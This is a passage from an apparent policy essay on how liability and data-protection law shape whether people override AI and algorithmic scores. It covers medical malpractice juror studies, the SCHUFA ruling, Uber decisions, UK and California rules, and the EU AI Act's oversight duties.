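In 2020, contradicting the AI lowered the doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the patient received. Giving the nonstandard dose lowered it by only 0.68 points, so the jurors gave the AI's advice nearly twice as much weight as medical custom. They rated a doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice lower (4.55) than one who followed its advice to give five times as much (5.09). Tobia and colleagues treat these ratings as roughly equivalent because they had decided in advance to disregard differences of less than half a standard deviation. But the difference was statistically significant, and it is the reverse of what the legal analysis predicts.

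The American replication found the same order, but the penalty for contradicting the AI was only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier figure. People may have learned in the meantime that AI makes mistakes, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. The researchers excluded nearly half of the second American sample under their preregistered rules, so the comparison is rough.

German doctors judged their fictional colleague more leniently overall. They clearly rated a doctor lower for giving nonstandard treatment against the AI's advice, but the 0.24-point penalty for giving standard treatment against it could easily be due to chance. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that all the groups weigh both the AI's advice and the standard of care. This is doubtful for the German doctors, since they rated nonstandard treatment as highly as standard treatment when the AI had recommended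 it.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied a more common situation, in which a radiologist misses something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment. More than 1,300 people read about two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality. The researchers randomly assigned them to versions with no AI, with an AI that also missed the problem, or with an AI that found it. Some also learned the AI's error rate.

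In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it. Agreement between the AI and the radiologist therefore lowered the share by about 6 percentage points at most, which could be chance with roughly 260 people in each version, while disagreement raised it by nearly 20.

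Jurors were less likely to side with the patient when they were told how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had also missed the bleed, a third of participants sided with the patient if they knew what share of its "all clear" results were wrong, compared with half if they did not. Bernstein says that people also have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts an AI once they know it is imperfect. He suggests that many otherwise assume AI "is magic and gets everything perfect."

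The error rate is relevant evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 of 1,000 emergency scans show a bleed, and the AI marks 18 of those 20 along with 98 of the 980 healthy scans. A radiologist reviewing the 116 marked scans should dismiss 98 of them, or 84%. A juror who hears only that the AI found this patient's bleed will imagine a doctor ignoring a reliable alarm, when most of the AI's alarms were false and dismissing those was part of the doctor's job.

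The same research group then tested whether the radiologist's working method affects how the radiologist is judged. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a study from March 2026 with 282 participants. In both versions, the AI marked a scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly found no bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) found a breach of the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it once before seeing the result and again afterward.

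Ujué Agudo recommended the same order for Spanish police, and it would supply the missing baseline in medicine too. The study can't show whether jurors were impressed by the independent first reading or just by there being two readings, because no version had two readings after the AI's result. A second reading also takes time that a busy department may not have.

### How far the experiments reach

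The participants each read a short story alone, whereas real jurors spend days on a case, hear opposing experts and deliberate. The stories also left no doubt about causation, which is often hard to prove, and they always ended in harm. Because an override causes this kind of harm only when the AI is right, the participants never judged a doctor who had rejected bad advice. The penalty for contradicting an AI may therefore be partly due to the AI having been right.

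Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Tobia and colleagues point out that jurors' views still matter in settlements, because both parties bargain based on what a jury would probably do. Penn State notes that settlements usually stay out of the public record and that trials take years. No published verdict appears to have depended on a doctor overriding an AI. In September 2026, Tacconelli and colleagues still cited the shortage of real cases as the reason for running experiments.

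There is even less evidence about doctors' conduct, and it is mainly what doctors say. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used an AI to find brain bleeds. Twenty-one were concerned about their legal position when they overrode it, and 20 said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions. Psychiatrists interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about lawsuits if their assessment of a patient differed from the AI's, but also about relying on an AI that was wrong.

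The worry may fade with use. British radiologists in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* were at first slightly wary of disagreeing with a program that prioritized chest X-rays. They soon became comfortable overriding it, partly because they had the patient's history and earlier images, which the program lacked. But they worked in the National Health Service, where a lawsuit may seem less likely than it does to an American radiologist.

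Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's coauthors, believes that fear of liability already discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He says patients undergo unnecessary scans and tests as a result. This is plausible, since research on medicine without AI suggests that lawsuits affect treatment. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where active-duty soldiers could not sue, and found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5% without measurable harm to patients. But nobody seems to have measured whether doctors override an AI less often when they expect a court to see its advice. A hospital could test this by varying how long it stores the AI's findings.

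### Blame without lawsuits

American doctors are easier to sue than the other officials and professionals covered so far. Judges have absolute immunity for their judicial acts, however mistaken. In Stump v. Sparkman (1978), the US Supreme Court applied this immunity to a judge who had approved the sterilization of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing.

Child welfare workers have less protection, but still a good deal. In federal lawsuits they can usually claim qualified immunity, which defeats the suit unless they violated a clearly established right. In DeShaney v. Winnebago County (1989), county workers had received repeated reports that a father was abusing his young son but left the boy at home, and the father then beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution had not required the county to protect the boy from his father. But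 parents can sometimes sue successfully over a wrongful removal. Federal liability therefore gives workers more reason to fear intervening than leaving a child at home. The staff and agencies in the earlier section on child welfare mostly feared not intervening, so lawsuits can't be the main source of their fear.

Some of the blame comes from employers, the press and prosecutors. In 2016, Los Angeles prosecutors charged four social workers with crimes over the death of Gabriel Fernandez, an eight-year-old killed by his mother and her boyfriend. The case ended in 2020 without a trial, but the workers had spent four years facing prison. Judges who stand for election can lose their jobs. Voters in Santa Clara County, California, recalled Judge Aaron Persky in 2018 because he had sentenced a Stanford swimmer to six months in jail for sexual assault. Persky had followed the probation department's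 recommendation of a short jail term. An official recommendation may therefore do little to protect a judge politically once a case becomes notorious, which is a reason for caution about Albright's model of bail judges.

Insurance also protects doctors only partly. The insurer normally pays the damages, so a lost case rarely ruins a doctor financially. But insurers must report malpractice payments to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that hospitals check before they let a doctor treat patients. The doctor also lives with the accusation for the years the case lasts.

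### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

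American law on medical software comes close to this. Courts have mostly been reluctant to apply product liability to the makers of healthcare software. Under product liability, a maker can owe damages for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. One reason for the reluctance is that the software only gives advice and the doctor makes the decision. The doctor's formal power to override the software helps protect the maker from liability, even if the doctor had no practical way to tell that the advice was wrong.

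The idea fits a doctor who follows an AI's bad advice better than it fits the radiologist in Bernstein's experiment. The AI in the experiment worked, and the jurors blamed the radiologist for not following it. Both doctors may be blamed, but only the first takes the blame for the machine's failure.

People with little control may also stop feeling responsible. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one. A simulated AI blocked the actions it classed as unsafe, which left some participants with all six and others with four, two or one. They could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever they did.

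Participants with a single option chose better than the others in the earlier rounds, but afterward they felt less responsible and thought they had understood less and contributed less to the crash. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The study measured only how participants judged responsibility, including their own, so we can't infer from it whom an outsider or a court would blame. It suggests that a little choice is enough to make people feel responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering choices that make no real difference. An official who may override a score but has no means of checking it is in much the same position as someone given such a choice.

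### Shields, safe harbors and shifting the bill

Doctors and hospitals currently carry the burden of liability for medical AI, Gerke told Medical Economics (2025). *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organization, called for laws protecting doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA also wants hospitals, insurers and technology companies to be responsible if they require a particular product and this results in harmful errors.

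The second proposal deals directly with compulsory use and seems fair, because an organization that imposes a tool should answer for the tool's mistakes. The first could make doctors defer to the AI even more, because it would mainly help those who follow wrong advice. A doctor who rejects correct advice would get little from it, since the AI made no error.

To see the effect, let p be the doctor's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, and suppose that either mistake would injure the patient equally. A doctor who cared only about liability would override the AI when

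p × chance of liability for rejecting right advice < (1 − p) × chance of liability for following wrong advice.

If the two chances of liability are equal, the doctor overrides whenever the AI is more likely wrong than right. Suppose instead that the chance is 75% for overriding correct advice and 50% for following wrong advice. The doctor then overrides only if p, the chance that the AI is right, is below 40%, and so follows some advice that is probably wrong. If a shield reduces the chance of liability for following wrong advice to zero, this doctor never overrides. Real doctors also care about their patients, but the shield would still push them toward the AI. In *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021) likewise expect doctors to rely on AI more if the law shields them when they use it, even when its recommendations are counterintuitive.

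A safe harbor for documented overrides would work in the other direction, by protecting doctors who meet stated conditions. The doctor might have to record a judgment before seeing the AI's, look again after any disagreement, and write down why the first judgment still seemed right. The patient could still prove that the doctor had read the scan carelessly, but could not use the AI's disagreement as evidence. The experiment with two readings suggests that jurors already give doctors some credit for this kind of procedure.

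Like other duties to give reasons, such a rule could discourage doctors from overriding the AI or lead them to give stock reasons. It would also keep useful evidence from a patient whose doctor had dismissed a good warning for a bad reason. A simpler rule would require lawyers who cite the AI's finding to also tell the jury its error rate. The jury would see all the evidence, and Bernstein's results suggest that it would judge the doctor less harshly. Courts would need these figures from the AI's makers, and the AMA already wants the law to make companies disclose performance data.

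Moving liability to hospitals or makers is easier to justify than only protecting doctors, because hospitals and makers control more of what goes wrong. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, reports that the AMA argues responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. A hospital chooses the tool and decides whether its radiologists have time to read a scan twice. The maker knows the most about the tool's errors, but contracts can make the customer pay for them. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's framework criticizes such indemnification clauses. Some companies are already accepting part of the risk. Tanner reports that Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has taken out malpractice insurance, and that the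 state is considering shared liability.

Shifting liability to the hospital or the AI's maker would not necessarily make overriding easier. A hospital that pays for its doctors' bad overrides has a reason to discourage all overrides, for instance by requiring a supervisor's approval. If the maker pays for every bleed its AI misses, it has a reason to make the AI flag more scans. Radiologists would then have more false alarms to dismiss, and each dismissal would carry the same risk of a lawsuit as before.

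## Data protection law: when a score counts as the decision

Malpractice law judges a doctor after a patient has come to harm, but European data protection law applies earlier, by restricting decisions that a machine takes without a person. Whether that restriction applies depends largely on how much the person using a score contributes to the decision. This section mostly covers credit scores, which come from statistical formulas, and software ratings of job applicants and drivers. Legislation requires lenders to assess whether borrowers can repay, while employers and ride-hailing platforms generally choose to use their systems.

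### What Article 22 restricts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example the regulation gives is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

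An organization may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person must still be able to get a human to intervene, to put their side of the case and to contest the result. These exceptions are narrower for sensitive data, such as health records. The organization must also tell people that it takes automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved."

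Whether Article 22 applies to a decision depends largely on whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose two banks use the same software, and it recommends refusing a loan. At the first bank the software sends the refusal itself, and at the second an employee clicks "confirm." Read literally, Article 22 protects only the first bank's customer. The second bank's customer can't use it to demand a human review, because in theory a human has already carried one out.

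### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, decided the leading case on Article 22, *OQ v Land Hessen*, in 2023. The case is usually called SCHUFA, after a private German company that sells credit scores based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved in the past.

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the Court calls OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete the entries she considered wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took the authority to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether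 calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, which SCHUFA's software produced automatically. The effect on OQ was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

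This moves the test for human involvement from the bank's loan decision to SCHUFA's calculation of the score. A bank employee who reads the score and refuses the loan acts after that calculation, so nothing the employee does can make the calculation less automated.

The CJEU treated the score as a decision mainly because customers could otherwise lose their protection when two companies split an automated decision between them. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it would not have made the decision, and the bank could not have provided one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

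Under the SCHUFA judgment, scoring of this kind is prohibited unless an exception applies. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorizes it. The Wiesbaden court had already expressed serious doubts about the relevant German provision, which regulates the use of credit scores but not their production.

A reasonable objection to the judgment is that it makes SCHUFA answerable for a policy choice that belongs to its customers. SCHUFA supplies a prediction, and each bank chooses the score below which it refuses a loan, much as American counties attach different recommendations to the same Public Safety Assessment. The legality of SCHUFA's work now depends on how the banks use its scores. The reply is that only SCHUFA can explain its scores, which is a convincing reason to make it explain them but a less convincing reason to treat it as having refused the loan.

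### How a court could tell that someone "draws strongly" on a score

The CJEU did not have to examine how banks behave. It relied on the referring court's description, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary website, points out. In a disputed case, someone would have to produce evidence of that behaviour, and the judgment contains two standards that could give different answers. One is how often a low score leads to refusal ("in almost all cases"), and the other is whether the score causes the refusal (a "determining role").

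Like an agreement rate, the frequency with which a bank refuses applicants with low scores doesn't show how much the scores affected its decisions. The bank might refuse 97 of every 100 such applicants, but its staff might have refused 90 of them anyway because of their incomes and debts.

Better evidence would come from comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff, as Albright did with Kentucky defendants. If the bank approves 85% of those just above its cutoff and 10% of those just below, and the two groups are otherwise almost identical, the score and its cutoff account for a difference of about 75 percentage points in approval rates. Banks have the records to calculate this. A court could also look at the bank's written credit policy, and at whether any employee has the authority, information and time to approve someone with a low score.

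No court seems to have said how strongly a score must influence a decision to count as the decision itself. Allegheny County's staff overrode 39% of the "mandatory" labels, so it is hard to say they followed the score in almost all cases. That is easier to say of Spanish police, who reportedly accept VioGén's level 95% of the time. However, a separate EU directive with a similar rule governs police work against crime, so SCHUFA does not apply directly to VioGén. A duty to consult a score doesn't establish that the score has enough influence, since most of Pennsylvania's judges ignored the one they had to consult.

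It is also unclear how far the judgment applies when one organization both calculates and uses the score. Such an organization can explain its own formula, so the gap in legal protection that worried the CJEU does not arise. But the Court's broad reading of "decision" seems to cover an internal score just as well.

### Lenders who must assess risk

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive required EU countries to apply its rules from November 20, 2026. A lender must thoroughly assess whether a consumer can repay, using information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. It may grant the credit only if the assessment indicates the consumer is likely to meet the obligations. The directive doesn't require lenders to buy any company's score.

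A legal duty to assess risk may still push lenders toward relying on a score. A lender who approves a loan despite a low score may later have to show a regulator why repayment seemed likely, whereas one who refuses a customer who would have repaid has little to explain. Doctors who see a high NarxCare score face a similar imbalance. The duty could therefore make lenders rely on a score so heavily that, under SCHUFA, the scoring company counts as making the decision.

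Under SCHUFA, a law that authorizes automated decisions must itself lay down safeguards to satisfy one of Article 22's exceptions. A bare duty to assess risk lays down none, so a scoring company would have difficulty arguing that such a duty authorizes automated assessment under that exception.

The directive deals with the problem more directly by giving consumers rights whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing. They can demand a clear explanation, give their own view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. These rights apply even when the processing isn't the sole basis for the decision, so a lender can't avoid them by having an employee click "confirm."

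### Explanations and symbolic reviewers

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled in case C-203/22 on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may be. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

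This kind of explanation would also help a human reviewer. A loan officer who learns that one missed payment made the difference can check whether the customer really missed it. But the right belongs to the customer, and the ruling doesn't require anyone to give the officer the same information.

Dutch courts have considered how much a human reviewer must contribute. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud. It said that a specialist team reviewed the software's warnings and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated anyone. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown that the human role was much more than symbolic. It treated the deactivations as automated decisions, which entitled the drivers to information about the logic behind them. The agreement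 of two employees was not enough without evidence of what they had done. This fits Skitka's finding that having a second person watch the display did not reduce errors.

In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, of €824,990,000. The French regulator, the CNIL, had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to its statement *Automated decisions* (2026), the fine concerned Uber's systems, which had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and had blocked others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention at all.

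*Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the authority also found that Uber had failed to tell drivers about the automated decisions. Uber is appealing, and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them. The size of the fine gives companies a strong reason to involve a person in the process. But because the authority found that no person was involved in Uber's decisions, the case offers little guidance on what that person would have to do.

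### The United Kingdom's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system based on safeguards. Under the new text, in the UK GDPR chapter *Rights of the data subject*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision." Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone. A risk score is a form of profiling, so heavy reliance on one counts against a finding of meaningful human involvement. The effect is close to that of SCHUFA, although that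 judgment does not bind British courts.

Organizations may now take significant decisions automatically for most purposes. They must inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter restrictions still apply to sensitive data. The government can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations stating that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A future minister could therefore declare a fairly cursory review sufficient. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) contains parallel rules for law enforcement, which cover only decisions with adverse effects.

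The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a human should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome,
- be able to influence the outcome,
- have the discretion and authority to change it,
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and
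- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement. Organizations should also record how the human took part. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement from human intervention, which happens only after an automated decision, when the person affected asks for it. A review on request is one of the safeguards and does not take the decision outside the rules.

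Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) records the regulator's earlier view that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalize them for overriding the system. The five criteria of 2026 leave this out, though the list isn't exhaustive. The omission matters because fear of blame has often discouraged overrides in the courts and agencies described earlier. The regulator also warned in 2019 that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. This is a sensible burden of proof, because it treats a high agreement rate as a reason to ask for evidence and not as proof of deference.

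The ICO had not finalized its guidance on AI and automated decisions by November 13, when its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed the guidance as forthcoming.

### What the regulator found in recruitment

The ICO examined automated recruitment tools, which typically give each candidate a score for "fit." According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers believed that their tools only supported decisions, because they told hiring managers to review the scores and choose candidates themselves. But the evidence indicated that in practice the employers were making solely automated decisions.

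In one case study, candidates were marked red, amber or green, and the manager could read all their answers. The manager had been trained to review every candidate, but concentrated on the green ones, looked at some of the amber ones, and glanced at the red ones before clicking to reject them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated.

The same manager, using the same screen, could therefore make some decisions that fall under the rules and others that don't. Successful candidates get a real human judgment, but rejected candidates, who need it more, may not. The average time spent per candidate would hide this. If the manager spends ten minutes on each of 20 green candidates and five seconds on each of 180 red ones, the average is more than a minute, although nobody has seriously considered 90% of the candidates.

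### The Joint Committee's report

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee concluded that existing law is patchy, that people often don't know when AI has affected them, and that those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it. It called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the committee also wants prior approval for high-risk systems and a duty to say when organizations use AI for decisions with significant effects.

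The committee wrote that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough." Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, explains that the committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

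Independence from the output is a harder test than any in the ICO's draft. A manager who sees a red mark on the dashboard before reading a candidate's answers might satisfy the ICO by reading them carefully afterward, but the mark may already have influenced that reading. The committee's standard seems to favor the practice in Douglas County, where teams reached a view before opening the score. The standard has no legal force for now. The government had two months to reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

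### Older limits on officials who take advice

English public law limited how far officials could rely on advice long before computers began to provide it. Its rules apply only to public bodies, but they apply whether or not a decision is "solely" automated.

The duty to inquire comes from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out its predecessor's plan to replace them. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the secretary. Lord Diplock said that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. An official who sees "high risk" and has reason to doubt it may therefore have to check what the score is based on. The duty is modest because courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its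 inquiries sufficient.

In 2020, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its statutory duty to consider equality by using facial recognition in public places without checking whether it was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer's wish to keep its data confidential did not excuse the police, because the duty was theirs.

When Parliament gives an official a choice, the rule against fettering discretion forbids the official from giving it up in advance. In British Oxygen v Minister of Technology (1970), a ministry refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The House of Lords let the refusal stand, because an authority may follow a policy as long as it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An official may likewise follow a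 score in most cases, but can't refuse to consider an argument that a particular case is different.

Another case from 1970, Lavender v Minister of Housing, is closer to the use of a score. The housing minister refused permission to dig gravel from good farmland because his policy was to refuse if the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide. A housing officer who always refuses applicants below a certain score would be open to the same criticism, for in effect letting a software company decide.

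Parliament can change this by statute, since the rule protects only the discretion that a statute leaves. The source of a restriction would therefore matter for a system like VioGén, whose ban on lowering the risk level comes from ministry instructions. If an English statute gave officers a free choice and only a department's instruction took it away, the instruction would be open to legal challenge. The remedy is usually limited, because a court that finds an error normally sends the decision back, and the official may lawfully reach the same result again.

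### California's definition

California's privacy agency defines human involvement in its regulations on automated decision-making technology, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, lending or healthcare, have until January 1, 2027 to comply. They must notify people beforehand and explain their use of the technology on request. They must also generally let people opt out, although in many cases they may offer an appeal to a human instead.

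The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A human is involved only if that person knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A recruiter who sees only a score, or who has all the relevant information but doesn't read it, does not meet this test.

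An earlier draft of the California regulations also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision, such as a score that a reviewer uses as the primary factor. This was close to the standard in SCHUFA, which covers decisions that draw strongly on a score. The agency removed the "key factor" language in 2025 after businesses objected to the scope of the rules. If a competent reviewer in California now reads the whole file but gives the score the most weight, the decision falls outside the regulations, whereas in the EU the company that calculated the score may itself have made an automated decision.

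### What a nominal human is worth

All three systems apply their strictest rules when no human is involved, which gives an organization a reason to involve one as cheaply as possible. An invented example shows how large the difference can be. An employer receives 10,000 applications and rejects 9,500.

| Approach | Staff time |
|---|---|
| A manager spends five minutes on every application | 833 hours |
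| Software decides, and 2% of rejected candidates obtain a 15-minute review | 48 hours |
| A manager spends ten seconds approving each result | 28 hours |

The last approach takes the least time, and it lets the employer avoid telling candidates about automated decisions and setting up a way to contest them. Under the ICO's reading, it is unlawful if the employer ignores the safeguards, but from the outside it looks like the first approach. Open automation takes only 20 hours more and gives the 190 people who ask for it a real review.

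The UK's reform may weaken this incentive. Under Article 22, an organization without a suitable exception can't make the decision unless a human is involved. In Britain, it often needs a human only to avoid the safeguards, so it has less to gain by pretending that one is involved. But many more people may face decisions that no human considers unless they ask.

Nominal human involvement does not remove every obligation. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, points out that decisions outside Article 22 often still carry human review and transparency duties under wider data protection law or public-sector rules. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems even when a person takes the final decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018) that many discrimination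 risks are similar whether a decision is fully or partly automated, since people may follow a computer blindly or use its advice to reduce their own responsibility.

Enforcement is harder because rejected candidates may not know they have reason to complain. An employer that classifies a ten-second glance as human involvement won't tell the candidate that software made the decision, so the candidate has no particular reason to ask how long anyone spent on the application. The ICO discovered the problem by asking employers how their managers worked, which a rejected candidate can't easily do.

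## The EU AI Act: a duty to enable people to disregard the system

Involving a person in a decision can take it outside the GDPR's strictest rules, but the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems regardless of who makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company can't take a system out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement."

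High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for listed uses in eight areas, among them hiring, credit, policing and the courts. The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system, and a ministry that builds its own tool can be both.

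The Act regulates the system that produces a risk score, but does not require any official to consult the score. That duty comes from a national statute, a ministry's instruction or an employer's policy. The Act mainly concerns machine learning, and it may not cover the checklists and regressions that produce most of the scores in earlier sections.

### What the provider must build in

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider may build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of its online edition of the Act, lists five things that an overseer must be able to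 do. The last column of the table adds an example of each for a risk score.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for a risk score |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect faults | Seeing error rates for each risk level, and a warning when records fail to load |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Learning how often colleagues have followed wrong scores |
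| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether "18" is a rank or a percentage |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Recording a different risk level |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Switching off automatic alerts that are plainly faulty |

The provider must enable overseers to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate", but Article 14 doesn't oblige overseers to do any of them. Clause (d) goes furthest, because it includes the choice "in any particular situation" not to use the system at all, which a duty to consult a score takes away.

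Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a security camera with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because two reviewers who each wrongly accept one false match in five will both accept only one in 25 if they work independently, whereas a second reviewer who simply trusts the first adds nothing. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This is a large exception, because the police and border authorities are the obvious users of this technology.

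### What the deployer must provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support." They must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. An inspector could compare those logs with the final decisions to calculate how often staff agreed with the system, but not how often they would have made the same decision without it.

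Article 26 leaves deployers free to organize their own staff and resources. It sets no minimum time per case and no limit on how many cases one person may oversee. A police force could therefore train its officers well and then assign each of them 100 victims. To object, a regulator would have to argue that the officers lacked "necessary support".

The Act's more general training duty, which is separate from the training requirement for overseers, has become weaker. Organizations that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Since *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act, they need only take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

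### Power to override without protection

The provider must therefore provide a suitable design, and the deployer must provide suitable people and working conditions. Neither article imposes a duty on the individual overseer or protects one who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong.

The words "authority" and "necessary support" come closest to protecting an employee who overrides the system. A regulator could argue that an employee has no real authority if the employer punishes every override that ends badly, and that such oversight is not effective. That is a fair reading, but it would lead to a penalty for the employer and would not give the employee a defense at a disciplinary hearing or in a lawsuit. Article 87 does protect individuals, by extending EU whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act. It covers an officer who reports that the screen has no override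 button, but not one who wrongly overrides the score.

In *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, Martínez Cristóbal (2026) writes that Spanish officials who contradict the system have to justify the decision to superiors and take the blame alone if somebody is hurt, whereas those who follow it can attribute a mistake to the protocol or the statistical margin of error. Martínez Cristóbal also argues that the Act's human overseer mainly serves to move legal responsibility onto an employee who merely validates results. These claims are hard to combine, since an employee who is protected from blame when following the system can't bear all the responsibility for it. The first fits the earlier evidence on blame better. The study relies on audits, official documents and theories of bureaucracy, so it explains the incentive well but does not measure how often officials give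 in to it.

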